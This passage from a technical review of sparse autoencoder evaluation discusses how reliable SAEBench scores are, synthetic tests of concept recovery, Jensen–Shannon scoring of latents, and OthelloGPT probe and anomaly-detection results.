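They also trained SAEs on artificial vectors with 3,200 known concepts in 100 dimensions. When some concepts were much rarer than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the concepts and the other three recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered concepts were common ones. This matters for safety monitoring, where the behaviour of interest may be rare.

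### Can the benchmarks tell SAEs apart?

The gap between trained and partly random SAEs is also close to the noise in the test. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports five runs of SAEBench on the same SAE, with only the random seed changed. It estimates that, with one latent, the accuracies of two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.721 and 0.692 is smaller than that, although the threshold is for single runs and Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three trained SAEs. The gain of about 0.14 from cosine scoring is far larger.

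SAEBench's original detection test uses only five datasets. When Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, a different variant scored highest on the original one-latent test for each seed. A newer version uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues and chooses the classifier's settings more carefully, which lowers the score difference needed to tell two SAEs apart to 0.004. It was the most reliable test Chanin examined, but similar SAEs were still hard to distinguish with it.

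To check whether this repeatable test also measures the right thing, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 known concepts. He matched each SAE's feature directions to the true ones and averaged the absolute cosine similarities. SAEs that recovered the true directions better by this measure also tended to have higher one-latent accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.70 for concepts common enough to fit in the SAE.

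With 16 latents, the correlation fell to 0.49 because the test had become too easy. Nearly every SAE scored above 99%, while the average cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 (angles of about 56° to 38°). An SAE can therefore detect concepts almost perfectly even when its feature directions are far from the true ones.

Two other SAEBench scores, which test whether switching off latents removes a concept without affecting others, were less reliable. In some settings they fell as training continued, and on one of them a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using these two scores.

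Another kind of test compares the full distributions of a latent's values on texts about different concepts. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses the *Jensen–Shannon distance* to measure how much these distributions overlap. The distance is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For example, if a latent takes a high value on 80% of sports articles and 20% of business articles, and a low value otherwise, the distance between the two distributions is 0.53.

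For news articles in four categories, the average distance was 0.366 for individual entries of Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors, 0.650 for an SAE with 16,000 latents and 0.709 for one with 65,000. SAEs also scored higher than individual entries on the other four datasets, which covered parts of speech, names, emotions and encyclopedia topics.

These scores show that latents separate concepts better than the original axes, but not that they are better than linear probes, which can use any direction. Fereidouni and colleagues' method also measures a latent's purity more than its usefulness as a detector, because it gives the maximum score to any latent that is active for only one concept, however rarely. A latent active on a single sports article and nothing else would score 1, yet miss almost every sports article.

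### A model with a known board

Board games let researchers check a model's internal concepts against the truth. OthelloGPT is a small transformer that learned to predict Othello moves from lists of legal moves, without seeing a board. Researchers know what is on each square and which moves are legal at every point in a game.

In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained linear probes on an Othello model's 512-entry activation vectors. One probe identified with 99.4% accuracy whether a square was empty, held the current player's disc or held the opponent's. Another distinguished legal from illegal moves with an AUC of 0.94.

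They also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activation vector moves from one turn to the next, compares that with the usual distance in legal games, and looks for a change between the four steps before a move and the four starting with that move. Its AUC for illegal moves was about 0.68 on raw activation vectors and about 0.75 on SAE codes from the best of eight SAE designs. Several other designs also beat the raw vectors.

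SAEs can thus help when there are no labelled examples, although choosing the best of eight designs makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it is. The labelled probe did much better, but on a different set of games, so the two AUCs are not exactly comparable. The result also gives little information about individual latents, because the detector uses the distance between whole codes.

How well an SAE represents the board depends heavily on its design. When Cao and colleagues compared the eight designs at similar sparsity, the F1 scores for reconstructing the board ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. Earlier, in 2024, Huben and colleagues reported that SAEs found only 9 of 180 board features in a test on OthelloGPT.
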